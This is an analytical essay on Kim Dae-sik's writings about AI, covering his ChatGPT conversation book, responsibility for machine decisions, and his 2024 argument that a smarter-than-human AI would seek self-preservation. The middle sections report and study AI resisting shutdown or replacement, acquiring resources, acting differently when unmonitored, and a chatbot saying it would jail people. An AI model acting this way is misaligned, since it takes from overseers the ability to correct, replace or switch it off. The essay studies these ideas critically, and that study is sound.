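# Kim Dae-sik on Living with Intelligent Machines and the Ethics of AI

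## Kim's background and first writings on AI, to 2023

Kim Dae-sik (김대식, in some English sources Dae-shik) is a South Korean brain scientist and a professor of electrical engineering at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon. Kim also writes books and newspaper columns about artificial intelligence for general readers. Kim often asks what a machine smarter than people might want, who is responsible for the decisions machines make, and what purpose people would still have once machines can do their intellectual work. Kim usually calls a good outcome coexistence, meaning that people and intelligent machines share a world in which people keep their dignity and some say over events. UNIST, a science university in Ulsan, announced a lecture by Kim in 2023 under the theme "Sustainability of Coexistence of Humans and Machines".

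Kim came to AI from the study of vision. According to KAIST, Kim received a doctorate in 1994 from the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research and Darmstadt University of Technology in Germany. That year Kim co-wrote a paper in *Nature* on the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to lines of a similar tilt and so form a map. The experimenters kept one eye of a young animal shut, then opened it and shut the other, and found that the map came back precisely. A 2000 paper described tracing columns of such cells with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a proxy for nerve activity. Another, in 2010, described using light to switch on chosen types of neuron and recording the MRI signal that followed. Kim taught at the University of Minnesota and Boston University before joining KAIST, where Kim's listed fields include brain reverse engineering, which means studying the finished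 brain to work out how it computes.

Kim also wrote popular books during this time. *Metaverse Sapiens* appeared in 2022, a book of conversations with ChatGPT in 2023, and a book on AGI in 2025.

### AGI, superintelligence and value alignment

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in large amounts of data. Kim's usual example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022.

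Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people can do. A program that plays the board game Go better than anyone alive is not AGI if it can't also draft a contract or plan an experiment.

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far surpasses human intelligence. AGI would match human abilities, while a superintelligence would do intellectual work that no person could do and that people might be unable to check. Many of the more alarming arguments about machines taking control depend on superintelligence, not just AGI.

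Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people want or ought to want. These can differ, since a person may want flattery but be better off with the truth. When people disagree, someone also has to decide whose wishes count. Alignment, which developers work on to prevent harm, differs from legal liability, which courts deal with after harm has occurred.

### Weak and strong AI after AlphaGo

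In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. According to a feature UNIST published that year, the public had asked before the match whether AI could beat a human, but soon after play began they were asking whether a human could beat AI. Kim's book *Human vs. Machine* (김대식의 인간 vs 기계) came out the same year.

Discussions of AI often divided machines into weak and strong, but the terms had no single fixed meaning. *The Problem of Distinction Between ‘weak AI’ and ‘strong AI’* (2017), a Korean philosophy paper, identifies three ways of drawing the line. Some writers contrast the creative human mind with anything a machine does. Others call an AI strong when it has the all-round ability of a person, and still others when it amounts to a species superior to people. The paper criticizes all three for assuming that humans and machines are opposed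 species and that intelligence can be ranked from weak to strong. These assumptions reinforce each other and turn a comparison of abilities into a contest for superiority.

In an April 2023 essay for Seoul National University's Asia Center, *챗GPT에게 묻는 한국의 미래* ("Asking ChatGPT about Korea's Future"), Kim (2023) calls AGI the first stage of strong AI and suggests that generative AI may already be turning into it.

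The essay leads up to that point with a history of AI as sixty years of hope and despair. Experts in the 1950s wanted Soviet papers in English quickly and estimated that automatic translation from Russian would take six months to develop. Researchers tried to explain the world to machines rule by rule, but after thirty years the machines still didn't understand it. An early attempt at machine learning in the 1980s also failed. Then in 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team in Toronto showed that a deep neural network, a design modelled on the brain, recognised objects better than any earlier program. Kim attributes this mostly to the huge number of pictures and amount of text that had accumulated on the internet. Language took longer because word order affects meaning and a machine has to keep track of earlier words as a sentence grows. Google researchers overcame that problem in 2017 with the transformer,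 the design behind large language models, which Kim likens to a probabilistic map of language.

This is somewhat harsh on the early decades. IBM's Deep Blue surpassed people at chess in 1997, as UNIST notes, though that success was narrow and Kim is looking for breadth.

Kim argues that nobody understands exactly how a large language model arrives at a fitting sentence. As the models grow, they gain unexpected abilities. No one taught ChatGPT grammar or logic, he writes, yet it forms correct sentences and reasons. Models ten, a hundred or a million times larger may therefore gain abilities that nobody can now name. Earlier systems kept to one field, but these models already work on any problem that people can put into words. Kim thinks it now seems possible that *Homo sapiens* will cease to be the "master of the Earth", and that this should worry people more than the loss of jobs.

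The step from size to new abilities is a fair extrapolation as far as it goes. If each larger model has surprised its makers, they should expect the next one to surprise them too, but they can't tell from this what its new abilities will be. The step from ability to mastery is weaker. A system that can solve any problem put to it in words still needs a goal, either its own or its owner's, and a hold on the physical world before it rules anything. Kim supplies neither in the essay. The philosophy paper describes this same slide from "as capable as people" to "above people", though it does not name Kim. Kim also does not ask in the essay what a strong AI would want, or suggest that people would have to justify their existence to one.

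### The conversations with ChatGPT

By then Kim had already written a book with ChatGPT, 챗GPT에게 묻는 인류의 미래 (roughly "The Future of Humanity, Asked of ChatGPT"), which names them both as authors. English-language newspapers have translated the title in several ways. Hwang (2023) calls it "Conversations with ChatGPT" in *ChatGPT sparks trend in publication and sales of related books*. KED Global's *Korea’s first ChatGPT-authored, AI-proofread book due this week* (2023) translates it as "Ask ChatGPT About the Future of Mankind" and says the publisher, Dong Asia, planned to release it on 28 February 2023.

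Kim talked with ChatGPT through January 2023, in more than ten sessions, about love, justice, happiness, death and God. The conversations were in English, and five people translated them into Korean, each taking the parts in their own field. ChatGPT supplied only the answers, and people handled the questions, the translation and the final judgment. Software did more of the work on another Korean book from the same month, *45 Ways to Find the Purpose of Life*. KED Global reports that ChatGPT did the research and wrote 135 pages in seven hours from a publisher's story ideas, and that translation software put them into Korean in two more hours.

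Kim compared ChatGPT's dull first answers to those of a seasoned politician, according to *AI Writer ChatGPT Emerges*, Asia Economy's report on the 27 February press conference for the book. Asked about the future, ChatGPT replied that it could be a dystopia or a utopia. After Kim told it to assume that it was an AI from the 31st century, it replied instead that people had lost their autonomy and freedom as they used AI more. Kim concluded that the skill in using ChatGPT lies in how one asks questions.

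The episode also shows that such a forecast has little predictive value. Nothing about the coming centuries had changed between the first reply and the second. Kim had asked for a character looking back from the 31st century, and that character needed a past to describe. Fiction about the far future often features the loss of freedom, so a system that continues text in the most fitting way had many examples to draw on.

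The same caution applies to the exchange Hwang picks out. Kim asked ChatGPT what heaven and hell were to it, and it replied, "Heaven to me is when everything works as programmed." People don't work as programmed, so Kim asked what it would do when humans failed to fit this utopia. It answered that it would try to convince them, but said "I'll put them in jail" if they kept getting in the way.

This exchange illustrates value alignment well: a machine takes smooth running as its highest good, finds that people disturb it, and moves from persuasion to force without ever having set out to harm anyone. A designer could learn from the story whoever told it. But it is weak evidence about ChatGPT's own tendencies, because the questions steer the answer. The first assumes that the program has a heaven, and the second assumes that people are spoiling it and asks what happens next. After that, only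 a few continuations are natural, and the machine as jailer is among the most familiar from films and novels. To find out whether a system tends towards coercion, an experimenter would have to ask the question in many neutral forms and count the answers, then give the system some real means of acting and watch what it did. Kim's book is a set of conversations and includes no such test.

Kim did not treat the replies as confessions either. At the press conference, Kim explained that ChatGPT does not understand a question and answer it, but puts together the best reply by drawing on more than 300 billion tokens, the words and fragments from which it builds sentences. In the epilogue Kim calls it "an existential echo or a mirror that reflects human thoughts and sentences". On that view, the threat of jail comes from what people have written about machines. Hwang quotes Kim as saying that ChatGPT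 was not yet an AI that thinks and judges on its own, but was a teaser for stronger AI to come, like the model house that goes up before a new city.

This fits poorly with the April essay. In February, ChatGPT gives "a good summary of man-made knowledge", while in April it reasons logically without having learned how and may already be on its way to AGI. The two descriptions are compatible if the mirror is today's machine and the reasoning is a first sign of tomorrow's, which seems to be what the model house is meant to convey. But enlarging a mirror doesn't give it new abilities. If the April description is right, the epilogue's comparison to a mirror already understated ChatGPT's abilities when Kim wrote it. The book leaves open how a reader could tell whether ChatGPT is thinking or only echoing people.

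*챗GPT에(게) 묻다* ("Asking ChatGPT"), a scholarly review of the book in the Korean journal 리터러시 연구 ("literacy research"), takes the reader's perspective. The reviewer first had three chatbots review the book. ChatGPT wrote smoothly but offered no fresh point of view, Google's Bard repeated its vocabulary and sentence openings, and Microsoft's new Bing quoted the book and gave its sources. The reviewer then argues that questions and answers produce meaning only when they come from curiosity about oneself, other people and the world, and when someone can understand what the words leave out. Only Kim brings these to the conversations in the book. The book is therefore good evidence of what a brain scientist wanted to know in January 2023 and of how the wording of a question affects a chatbot's answers.

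### Who answers for a machine's decision

Kim's 2023 statements mostly address responsibility indirectly. Kim came closest to a rule in an October keynote at a women leaders' forum in Seoul, arguing that machines should mass-produce intellectual work and experts should verify and select the results. Asia Economy's *Professor Kim Dae-sik* (2023) reports the speech. Kim said that factory automation had raised productivity throughout the twentieth century, while office productivity stood still because nobody could automate thinking. Kim's example was Tolstoy, who took six years to write *War and Peace* and could not have written it in six minutes even with the most advanced computer. Generative AI, Kim said, makes the mass production of intellectual work possible. In support of the proposed division of work, Kim cited an experiment from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which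 people's ideas tended towards the average, while a machine's included very good ones and very strange ones.

This is sound advice for generating ideas. A company that needs one new product can ask for a hundred suggestions and discard ninety-nine. A wide spread makes the best suggestion better, and the bad ones only take time to read. The advice doesn't suit decisions about people, because a company that has software score a hundred employees acts on every score, so any strange score affects an employee.

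In February, Kim also warned that ChatGPT "creates lies in a very stylish way" and could produce convincing fake news in bulk. As a remedy, Kim mentioned watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words that a detector can pick up. A watermark can show where a text came from, but not whether it is true. According to Asia Economy, Kim estimated that the method worked on texts longer than half an A4 page; shorter texts have too few words for the pattern to show. Only the company that runs the model can add the pattern, so this is the one place where Kim's remarks imply a duty for developers.

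ChatGPT, not Kim, wrote the April essay's call for guidelines on the ethical use of AI and stricter supervision of personal data. The call is part of ChatGPT's reply to a request for an essay on Korea's opportunities and dangers. Kim prints the reply before revealing that ChatGPT wrote it, and remarks that the content is not especially fresh.

Kim wrote a preface for the 2023 Korean edition of *The Age of AI*, by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Librairie Coréenne, a Korean bookshop in France, prints a short extract on its page for the edition, *The Post-AI World*, and gives the preface's title in machine translation as "Generative AI: The Questions It Asks Sapiens". Kim writes there that AI used to work in back rooms, picking goods for an online shop or sending the nearest taxi, but that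 generative AI is different. Kim asks what people will be able to do once machines mass-produce the results of intellectual labour. In an introduction on the same page, the publisher asks whether an employee could accept it if an AI passed them over for promotion, and whether a general should follow an AI's advice to strike an enemy country. Readers could mistake these questions for Kim's.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher do answer them: whoever makes a crucial decision must be human, properly qualified, able to give reasons, and not anonymous. This is more exact than the demand in *Prepare for AI Lies*, Asia Economy's review of the book, that humanity "hold AI accountable". A program has no money to pay damages and no job to lose, so calling it accountable mostly excuses the people around it.

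The promotion case shows how far Kim's rule extends. Suppose a firm buys software that scores its staff, and a manager turns an employee down after reading a low score. The developer chose the data and the tests, so it should answer for scores lowered by something irrelevant, such as a gap in employment for illness, and should tell buyers what the software can't judge. The firm, as operator, decided to use the software, and it decides whether the score is advisory or final, how long the manager has to consider it, and whether the employee can appeal. The manager, as user, has to compare the score with what the employee has done and then sign the decision.

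Kim's "verify and select" applies to the manager, but it is harder to follow than it sounds because, as Kim writes in the April essay, nobody knows exactly how a language model arrives at its output. If the scoring software is built on such a model, the manager can check the facts about the employee but not the reasoning behind the score. A manager who judges the facts afresh hardly needs the score, while one who simply follows it can give the employee no reason except that the score was low, which fails the test that Kissinger and the others set. The score is still of some use when it differs from the manager's own view, because the manager can then recheck the file. Overruling the score is also risky. The publisher of the Korean edition suggests that a leader who ignores a machine's better judgement in a war or a disaster might look negligent, and a manager could face the same charge.

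Suppose the manager checks carefully and the decision still turns out to be wrong and unfair. Neither Kim's essay nor the reports of the press conference and the keynote cover whether the developer would share the cost with the firm, or whether the employee would have to prove a fault in software that nobody can read. Korean lawyers were working on questions of this kind years earlier. Lee Seung-jun (2017), in *자율주행자동차 사고시 형사책임에 따른 ‘자율주행자동차의 운행과 책임에 관한 법률안’ 시도*, drafted a statute on the operation of self-driving cars and liability for their accidents. The draft covers safety standards, compulsory insurance, damages, the division of criminal responsibility, and penalties. Kim's rule could not replace any of these, least of all on the road, where a car brakes or fails to brake before an expert can verify anything.

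## What a machine smarter than people would want: Kim's argument of 2024

In 2024 Kim asked what would follow if a machine had wants of its own. The essay on Korea's future had left out this question, and lawyers who draft rules for self-driving cars can assume that the car is carrying out somebody's purpose. Kim answered the question most fully in *Will AI Also Try to Have a Unique Self?*, a column that Asia Economy published on 31 October 2024. It was the ninth in a monthly series on art and creation in the era of generative AI, which the newspaper had announced in *Introducing Columns by Renowned Foreign Scholars and Leading Media*.

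### Intelligence as power

Kim argues that people can fry and eat chickens, which surely don't want to end up in hot oil, because people are smarter. Kim defines power as the ability to impose something unwanted on others, and concludes that on Earth intelligence has always been power. Kim suggests that if the planet had a constitution, its first sentence might be that the smartest being can change the Earth as it likes. A machine that surpassed human intelligence would become that being, and its wants would then affect people as much as people's wants now affect chickens.

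The comparison shows that a powerful being can do terrible harm without malice, as people do to chickens. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly argues in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably regret it by now.

But Kim's claim oversimplifies history. People 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as today's but changed little of the planet. Most of their power came later, with farming, writing and tools that each generation could pass on to the next. A very intelligent machine would likewise need control over the physical world, which Kim's 2023 essay left out. Its owners would probably supply much of that control, because a machine that can't do anything is of little use to them. Kim's conclusion could therefore still come true, but it would depend on many human decisions.

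### Maslow's hierarchy with the human parts removed

Kim admits that nobody knows what such a machine would want, since nobody has met one, and so turns to what people want. The psychologist Abraham Maslow arranged human needs in a hierarchy in which people satisfy their biological needs first, then seek safety, love, esteem and finally self-actualisation, the wish to become what they are capable of becoming. Kim grants that the theory has its critics and goes through its levels. Machines have no biological needs, and love and esteem would mean nothing to them, which leaves safety and self-actualisation.

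Kim excludes love and esteem because a machine would not feel them, but he keeps safety because it is useful, whatever the machine feels. Applying the first test consistently would exclude safety too. Applying the second would restore most of the hierarchy, because a machine needs electricity and spare parts, and it also has a use for esteem, since people give more work and freedom to a system they trust.

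Crossing items off a list of human wants also can't reveal a want that people don't have. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) described a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its designers tell it to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and raise the counter directly. No level of Maslow's hierarchy corresponds to wanting a higher counter. Kim attributes people's shared wants to their evolution as one species in one environment, which is a good reason not to expect a machine to have the same wants.

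Three months earlier, in the column *Do Machines Also Feel Longing?*, Kim had suggested another way a machine could acquire human wants. The column cites two sceptics. Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta, held that a language model that learns only from documents could never have autonomy, here meaning goals of its own. The neuroscientist Christof Koch held that AI could understand the idea of a self but not experience one. Kim replies that a machine might still imitate people who have feelings if it understood how they choose. Kim also asks whether the difference in cause matters much if an act of simulated hatred is identical to an act of real hatred.

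It matters very little to anyone affected. But this reply undercuts the October column, because a system that learns from human writing could act as though it craved love or esteem, even if they meant nothing to it. Human writing is full of people who crave them.

### Why a machine would stay switched on

The column's best-supported claim is about self-preservation. Kim argues that an AI which understood that it could think would want to keep that ability, because it could not carry out its assigned tasks if it ceased to exist. Survival would be an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps to reach another goal, and not a response to fear of death.

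The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made this argument long before in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It plays no chess while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Omohundro calls tendencies like this drives and expects them in advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". Russell's version, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Russell writes that death isn't bad in itself for such a robot, but it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead.

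Neither example requires the robot to understand that it can think. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a post about a debate between Russell, LeCun and others, quotes Russell's claim that the point is simple mathematics, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else, and a person nearby may switch it off on the way with probability *p*. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it has a button that disables the person, pressing it raises the expected reward to 1, so the robot presses it however small *p* is.

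The result depends on coffee being the only thing that counts toward the robot's reward. If pressing the button lowers that reward by *c*, because the designers gave some weight to the person's safety, the robot can expect 1 − *c* from pressing and will press only when *p* is greater than *c*. A large enough *c* solves the problem in this toy case, but in the real world designers would have to set the right weights for situations they haven't thought of.

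Kim's step therefore holds only under three conditions. The system has to plan ahead, or it can't consider how its shutdown would affect the task. It also needs some way to affect whether it stays on, which many programs lack. Finally, stopping must not serve its goal better than continuing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state this last condition for a machine that makes paperclips, which has an incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that its destruction would leave the universe with fewer paperclips. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, allows an exception for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but thinks they don't matter for most real systems.

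Less perverse exceptions are easy to find. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* bases self-preservation on the assumption that an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its goals. A robot has no such reason to resist replacement once its owner has a better one for the same job. Kim writes of "tasks assigned", and many tasks come to an end. A robot whose only task was to make one cup of coffee has no such reason to resist replacement either, once it has served the coffee.

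Russell also proposes a design that would give a machine a reason not to disable its off switch. The machine's only purpose is to serve human values, but it is uncertain what they are. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Going ahead without the owner's check is worth 2 on average. If the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one and will switch the machine off before a bad one, the average rises to 6, so the machine does better with a working switch. The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more certain whether the plan is good, or if the owner often switches it off by mistake.

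In experiments in 2025 and 2026, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. However, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that, in its own test, a response that favours staying on does not show that a model has a motive to survive.

Kim applies the reasoning only to safety. Omohundro argues that, by the same logic, the chess robot should also acquire resources, copy itself and resist any change to its goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the part about resources formally. They divide a universe into regions and give an agent a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each region's final state and adds up the numbers. The agent picks the feasible plan with the highest total. Extra resources can only widen its choice of plans, so it has a reason to collect them even from regions whose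 final state doesn't affect its total. It trades with others only while trade brings in more than force would.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their results hold only as far as such simple models apply to reality. Still, their work puts the chicken argument in mathematical form, with people living in a region that the agent doesn't care about. Kim's column contains both halves of the argument but doesn't connect them. It ends with an AI that contemplates and meditates, which may not be harmless, because it would still need electricity.

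### A self apart from other machines

That ending comes from Kim's treatment of self-actualisation. Kim writes that people can't survive alone and depend on a collective intelligence, which requires communication. But language is ambiguous and slower than thought. Kim suggests that people may have developed a separate "I" because they could never share everything in their heads. AIs could share all their knowledge and experience as soon as they connected, and "having the same knowledge and experiences means, ultimately, being identical." Unlike an ant, though, an AI would almost certainly understand that an individual self is possible. Kim concludes that a future AI might therefore want most of all a self of its own, separate from other AIs.

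Kim's claim about identity confuses having the same contents with being the same thing. Two copies of a novel have the same contents, but one can burn while the other stays on the shelf. Two machines with identical memories would still be two machines, since an engineer could switch off one and leave the other running. If one then spent the afternoon on a tax return and the other on a poem, their experiences would differ until they connected again. Perfect sharing is also harder than Kim assumes, because language models of different designs have no common internal code and mostly exchange text, much as people do.

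If the sharing worked perfectly, it would weaken Kim's own case for self-preservation, which is that a machine must survive to complete its task. If a hundred machines had the same knowledge and abilities, the others could still complete the task after any one of them was lost. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, accepts that losing one copy among many is less catastrophic, but expects each copy to keep protecting itself because it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. That reason would not apply to machines that shared everything, because each could be as sure of the others' commitment as of its own.

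Knowing that something is possible is no reason to want it, either. Most people know that hermits exist but don't want to become one. On Kim's account, people did not develop a self because they wanted one. It was a by-product of slow language, and machines that share everything at once would lack that cause. Kim also shifts from self-actualisation, which means developing one's abilities, to being different from everyone else, without explaining why. A machine could fully develop its abilities and still be exactly like another machine.

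A better argument for the separate self is that identical machines make the same mistakes, so a group of them might work better if its members differed and could catch one another's errors. That would give them an instrumental reason to stay distinct, though it is far from showing that this is what a machine might want most. The imitation that Kim described in July is another possible explanation. Novels, diaries and memoirs are full of people who want to be somebody in particular, and a machine that had learned from them might behave as if it wanted the same, without having reasoned about selves at all.

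### Choi Jae-chun's reply

Kim had already heard the evolutionary biologist Choi Jae-chun, of Ewha Womans University in Seoul, express a doubt about the self. Kim and the choreographer Kim Hye-yeon interviewed Choi on 2 July 2024. Asia Economy's *Evolutionary Biologist Choi Jaecheon Talks About AI and Humans* is an AI-translated English version of the conversation, so the wording is approximate.

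The two interviewers raised the worry that AI systems might develop free will as they grow, or behave as if they had it. Choi asked whether having a self means thinking that one must continue to exist. Choi was not convinced that it does, because a being might just exist and do something.

This is a good objection to Kim's later suggestion that a machine would want to go on thinking as soon as it understood that it could. It doesn't apply to the chess robot, which stays on in order to play chess and needs no self. Choi then partly concedes, saying that living things have continued by reproducing and that AI would probably find the meaning of its existence in continuity and reproduction too. Biology doesn't support this very well. Animals want to survive and breed because they descend from animals that did, whereas developers keep the models that are useful. An AI could still copy itself as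 a means to another goal, as Omohundro's robot might, because more copies could play more chess.

Choi is also less sure than Kim about who holds first place. People are the smartest in most fields, Choi says, but termites survive in the desert, where a person would soon die. They also build towers without a blueprint, and the temperature inside varies by less than two degrees. People have taken their place at the top of the food chain as permission to treat the animals below them carelessly, though nobody gave them that permission. This is the weak point in Kim's imaginary constitution, which sets out what the smartest being is able to do but not what it is allowed to do.

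When asked how people should respond if an AI wanted to know why it existed, Choi answered that coexistence was the solution. More than twenty years of observing nature had persuaded Choi that animals that cooperate do better than those that don't. Choi said people should hand tasks to AI and work out how to share the resulting wealth fairly, but worried about whether the machines would want to coexist. Choi suggested that people fear AI because they unconsciously remember how they have treated animals, and that machines might come to think about people the way people think about animals.

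The worry is better founded than the hope. Choi's example of cooperation is between people and their gut microbes, but cooperation is easy there because people can't live without the microbes. A machine that no longer needed people would not have that reason to cooperate. Russell similarly objects to the hope for human-machine teams because they can't work unless the machines share people's goals. However, a machine would copy the way people treat animals only if it took human conduct as its model. Russell instead wants machines to learn from human conduct what people want. A household robot should learn from its owner's mornings that the owner wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

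### Where the wants come from

Kim's question is a good introduction to value alignment for newspaper readers. He replaces the killer robots of *The Terminator* with a machine that has ordinary reasons for what it does, and shows that such a machine could resist people without hating them. But the machine in the column seems to arrive at its wants by thinking about itself. Kim mentions assigned tasks without asking who assigned them, or whether those people described what they really wanted. Russell argues that letting the machine choose its own goals wouldn't solve this, because it would need criteria for choosing, and someone would have to make sure the criteria were safe.

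Training can give a model a desire to survive, whether or not its developers intend it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned from sample answers to defend their own continued operation, without needing to discover that they could think. In one sample, the reply to "Are you alive?" denies biological life and then explains that shutdown would destroy accumulated context and unfinished work. The experimenters tested the trained models in 36 scenarios. In each, an auditor model questioned the trained model for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. Sample answers that gave the model a personal stake in continuing had the strongest effect. One conversation scored 8 because the model argued openly for staying on, without refusal or deception.

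*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists separate research areas for defining a system's purpose, building the system, and verifying that it works as specified. Kim's column doesn't discuss verification. The chatbot that threatened people with jail in 2023 showed that asking the machine is not an adequate way to verify it.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a better method. The experimenters give a model the test scores of two systems, one in use and a higher-scoring candidate to replace it. They tell the model that it is the system in use and ask whether to make the replacement, then ask again after telling it that it is the candidate. A model that decides by the scores gives the same answer both times, so one that favors the old system only when assigned that role shows a bias. Kim's reasoning can't explain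 this bias, since the replacement would do the assigned task better.

Other tests look for the reasons behind the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes five unfinished texts about an assistant that argues against its own shutdown, among them a bug report and an internal note. Each stops where the explanation should come. Like Kim's question to ChatGPT about heaven, these openings assume a lot, so an experimenter would also have to try them on a model without the behaviour. In the internal note, the assistant starts to oppose its replacement only when nobody is monitoring it. A test could miss this behaviour if the model recognised that it was being tested.

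## What people would still be for: art, science and the "in-between human", 2024 to 2025

Seven months before asking what a machine might want, Kim opened the same Asia Economy series by asking why people should go on making pictures and novels if machines can produce them without limit. Kim later wrote that AI would affect human identity and dignity more deeply than it would affect manufacturing, finance or defence. Kim returned to this effect repeatedly in columns and interviews in 2024 and 2025, first in relation to art and then to science.

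### Art after the mass production of imagination

Kim's column *Art in the AI Era*, published on 7 March 2024, starts with the First World War. Young men came home blind or without limbs and said the war had been nothing like the wars in novels or on the statues of European cities. Courage and skill had counted for little against the machines that states could mass-produce. The German philosopher Walter Benjamin expected mass production to affect art just as severely. If a factory can print thousands of copies of a painting that nobody can tell from the original, there seems little reason to visit the gallery.

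Kim thinks generative AI is now making Benjamin's worry real, but the change Kim describes goes beyond copying existing works, as a camera does, because generative AI also makes it easy to invent new ones. A person who asks a program to draw Benjamin talking with a robot gets a picture that did not exist before, which Kim calls "a truly new creation", and can then have a million more. Kim adds that people have spent thirty years putting their thoughts and memories on the internet, so a model trained on them may have absorbed humanity's dreams and fears along with its sentences.

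Kim then returns to an example from the 2023 keynote, the six years Tolstoy spent on *War and Peace*. Kim suggests that a machine may someday write a novel of the same length, 1,200 pages, in six seconds, and asks why anyone should struggle for six years when people no longer make plates and bowls by hand.

Some people still make plates and bowls by hand, and some buyers pay well over the factory price for them. But factories ended the need for potters, and most potters lost their livelihoods. Novelists could likewise be free to write but rarely able to make a living from it. The column doesn't address how they would support themselves.

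Kim's own answer draws on the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the artist Nam June Paik. Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, imagined in 1950 that automated machines would transform industry, politics and art. Paik concluded that art for people living among such machines mattered more than art made with them. Kim agrees, and thinks art should reflect on the meaning of existence. Perhaps its most important task, in his view, is to keep people from forgetting such questions and from forgetting that they are still human.

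In the column, Kim argues only that people have a reason to go on making art about the meaning of existence. He does not claim that a machine could never write a good novel on the subject, which would be hard to reconcile with the new creations and some of the human fears he has just credited to machines. His argument still has a gap, because a reader can start thinking about death after reading a machine's novel, just as after reading Tolstoy's. If the point of art is to keep its audience asking such questions, the books that do this don't obviously have to be written by people.

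Two of Kim's own examples could fill the gap. The first is the novelist who spends six years on a book about war and so spends six years thinking about war, which nobody does when the novel is produced in six seconds. The second is the wounded soldiers. A program trained in 1913 on every war novel in Europe would have produced more stories of heroic war, and it took people who had been at the front to say that the novels were wrong. The soldiers' example is a better argument for memoirs and reporting than for fiction, and it gets weaker once machines can learn from the soldiers' accounts too.

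### Science without humans

Kim's column of 2 January 2025, *The Secrets of the Universe AI Will Discover, Humans May Not Understand*, is gloomier. Kim proposes that the more an animal understands the world, the better it predicts events and chooses how to survive. Most of the future repeats the past, so a good memory helps. Kim writes that people have the largest brains of any animal for their body size and therefore notice patterns that other animals miss. (This is not literally true, since some small ants have larger brains for their weight, but the human brain is far larger than expected for a mammal of that size.) A hunter who knows that zebras come to the river every morning can wait there instead of chasing them.

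Patterns don't help people predict events that don't repeat on a schedule, such as lightning setting fire to a vine. But someone who knows what causes fire can strike a flint, and by the same reasoning can shake a tree without waiting for the wind, or bait a hook. Kim is right to treat finding causes as a separate step from finding patterns. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't make it rain, and only knowledge of causes shows which actions will have the desired effect. Kim writes that this knowledge let people use nature as a tool where they had once suffered it as fate. They also looked for patterns and causes in things they couldn't reach, such as the sun and the sky. Kim suggests that myths and religions probably began this way, and sees modern science as the same effort carried on with mathematics and experiments.

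Finally, Kim asks whether it wouldn't be natural to leave research to AI if it can control telescopes and particle accelerators and design new experiments. Such an AI might find patterns and causes that nobody knew to look for. People might never understand them, no matter how much the AI explained, just as ants will never understand quantum mechanics.

This ending doesn't fit Kim's opening definition of understanding. An AI might produce a formula that makes no sense to anyone but predicts earthquakes to the day. People who used it would predict and survive better, so by that definition they would understand earthquakes better than before. To say that they had understood nothing, Kim would need a stricter definition that also requires seeing why the formula works, and the column doesn't give one.

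Much of the comparison's force also comes from the choice of animal. An ant has no language for asking questions and no way to test an answer. Nobody alive in 1700 could have followed quantum mechanics, but students with the same kind of brain learn it today because mathematicians and physicists have since developed the notation and ideas that lead to it. A person who is stuck can ask for a simpler case or smaller steps, now even from the machine that found the result. Some results may still be too long or too strange for anyone to take in. Kim says only that people "might" never understand, but the comparison with ants makes this sound certain.

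People can also check results they couldn't have found. Anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 times 97 is 8,633 without knowing how a machine found the two factors. But a program can confirm that every step of a very long proof follows from earlier ones, and the reader may still have no idea why the theorem is true or what would happen if one of its assumptions changed. That reader could rely on the theorem and build on it, which an ant can't do with quantum mechanics, but would still lack the understanding that draws many people to science.

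Theoretical computer scientists ran into this problem in 2026. STOC, a leading conference in the field, now requires a video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the requirement to AI tools, which have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problems or why anyone wanted them solved. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers, and the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another in person.

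STOC's *Author Video Instructions* requires a listed author to appear on screen for 20 to 30 minutes and explain the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties along the way. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. The written paper must still contain every proof. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

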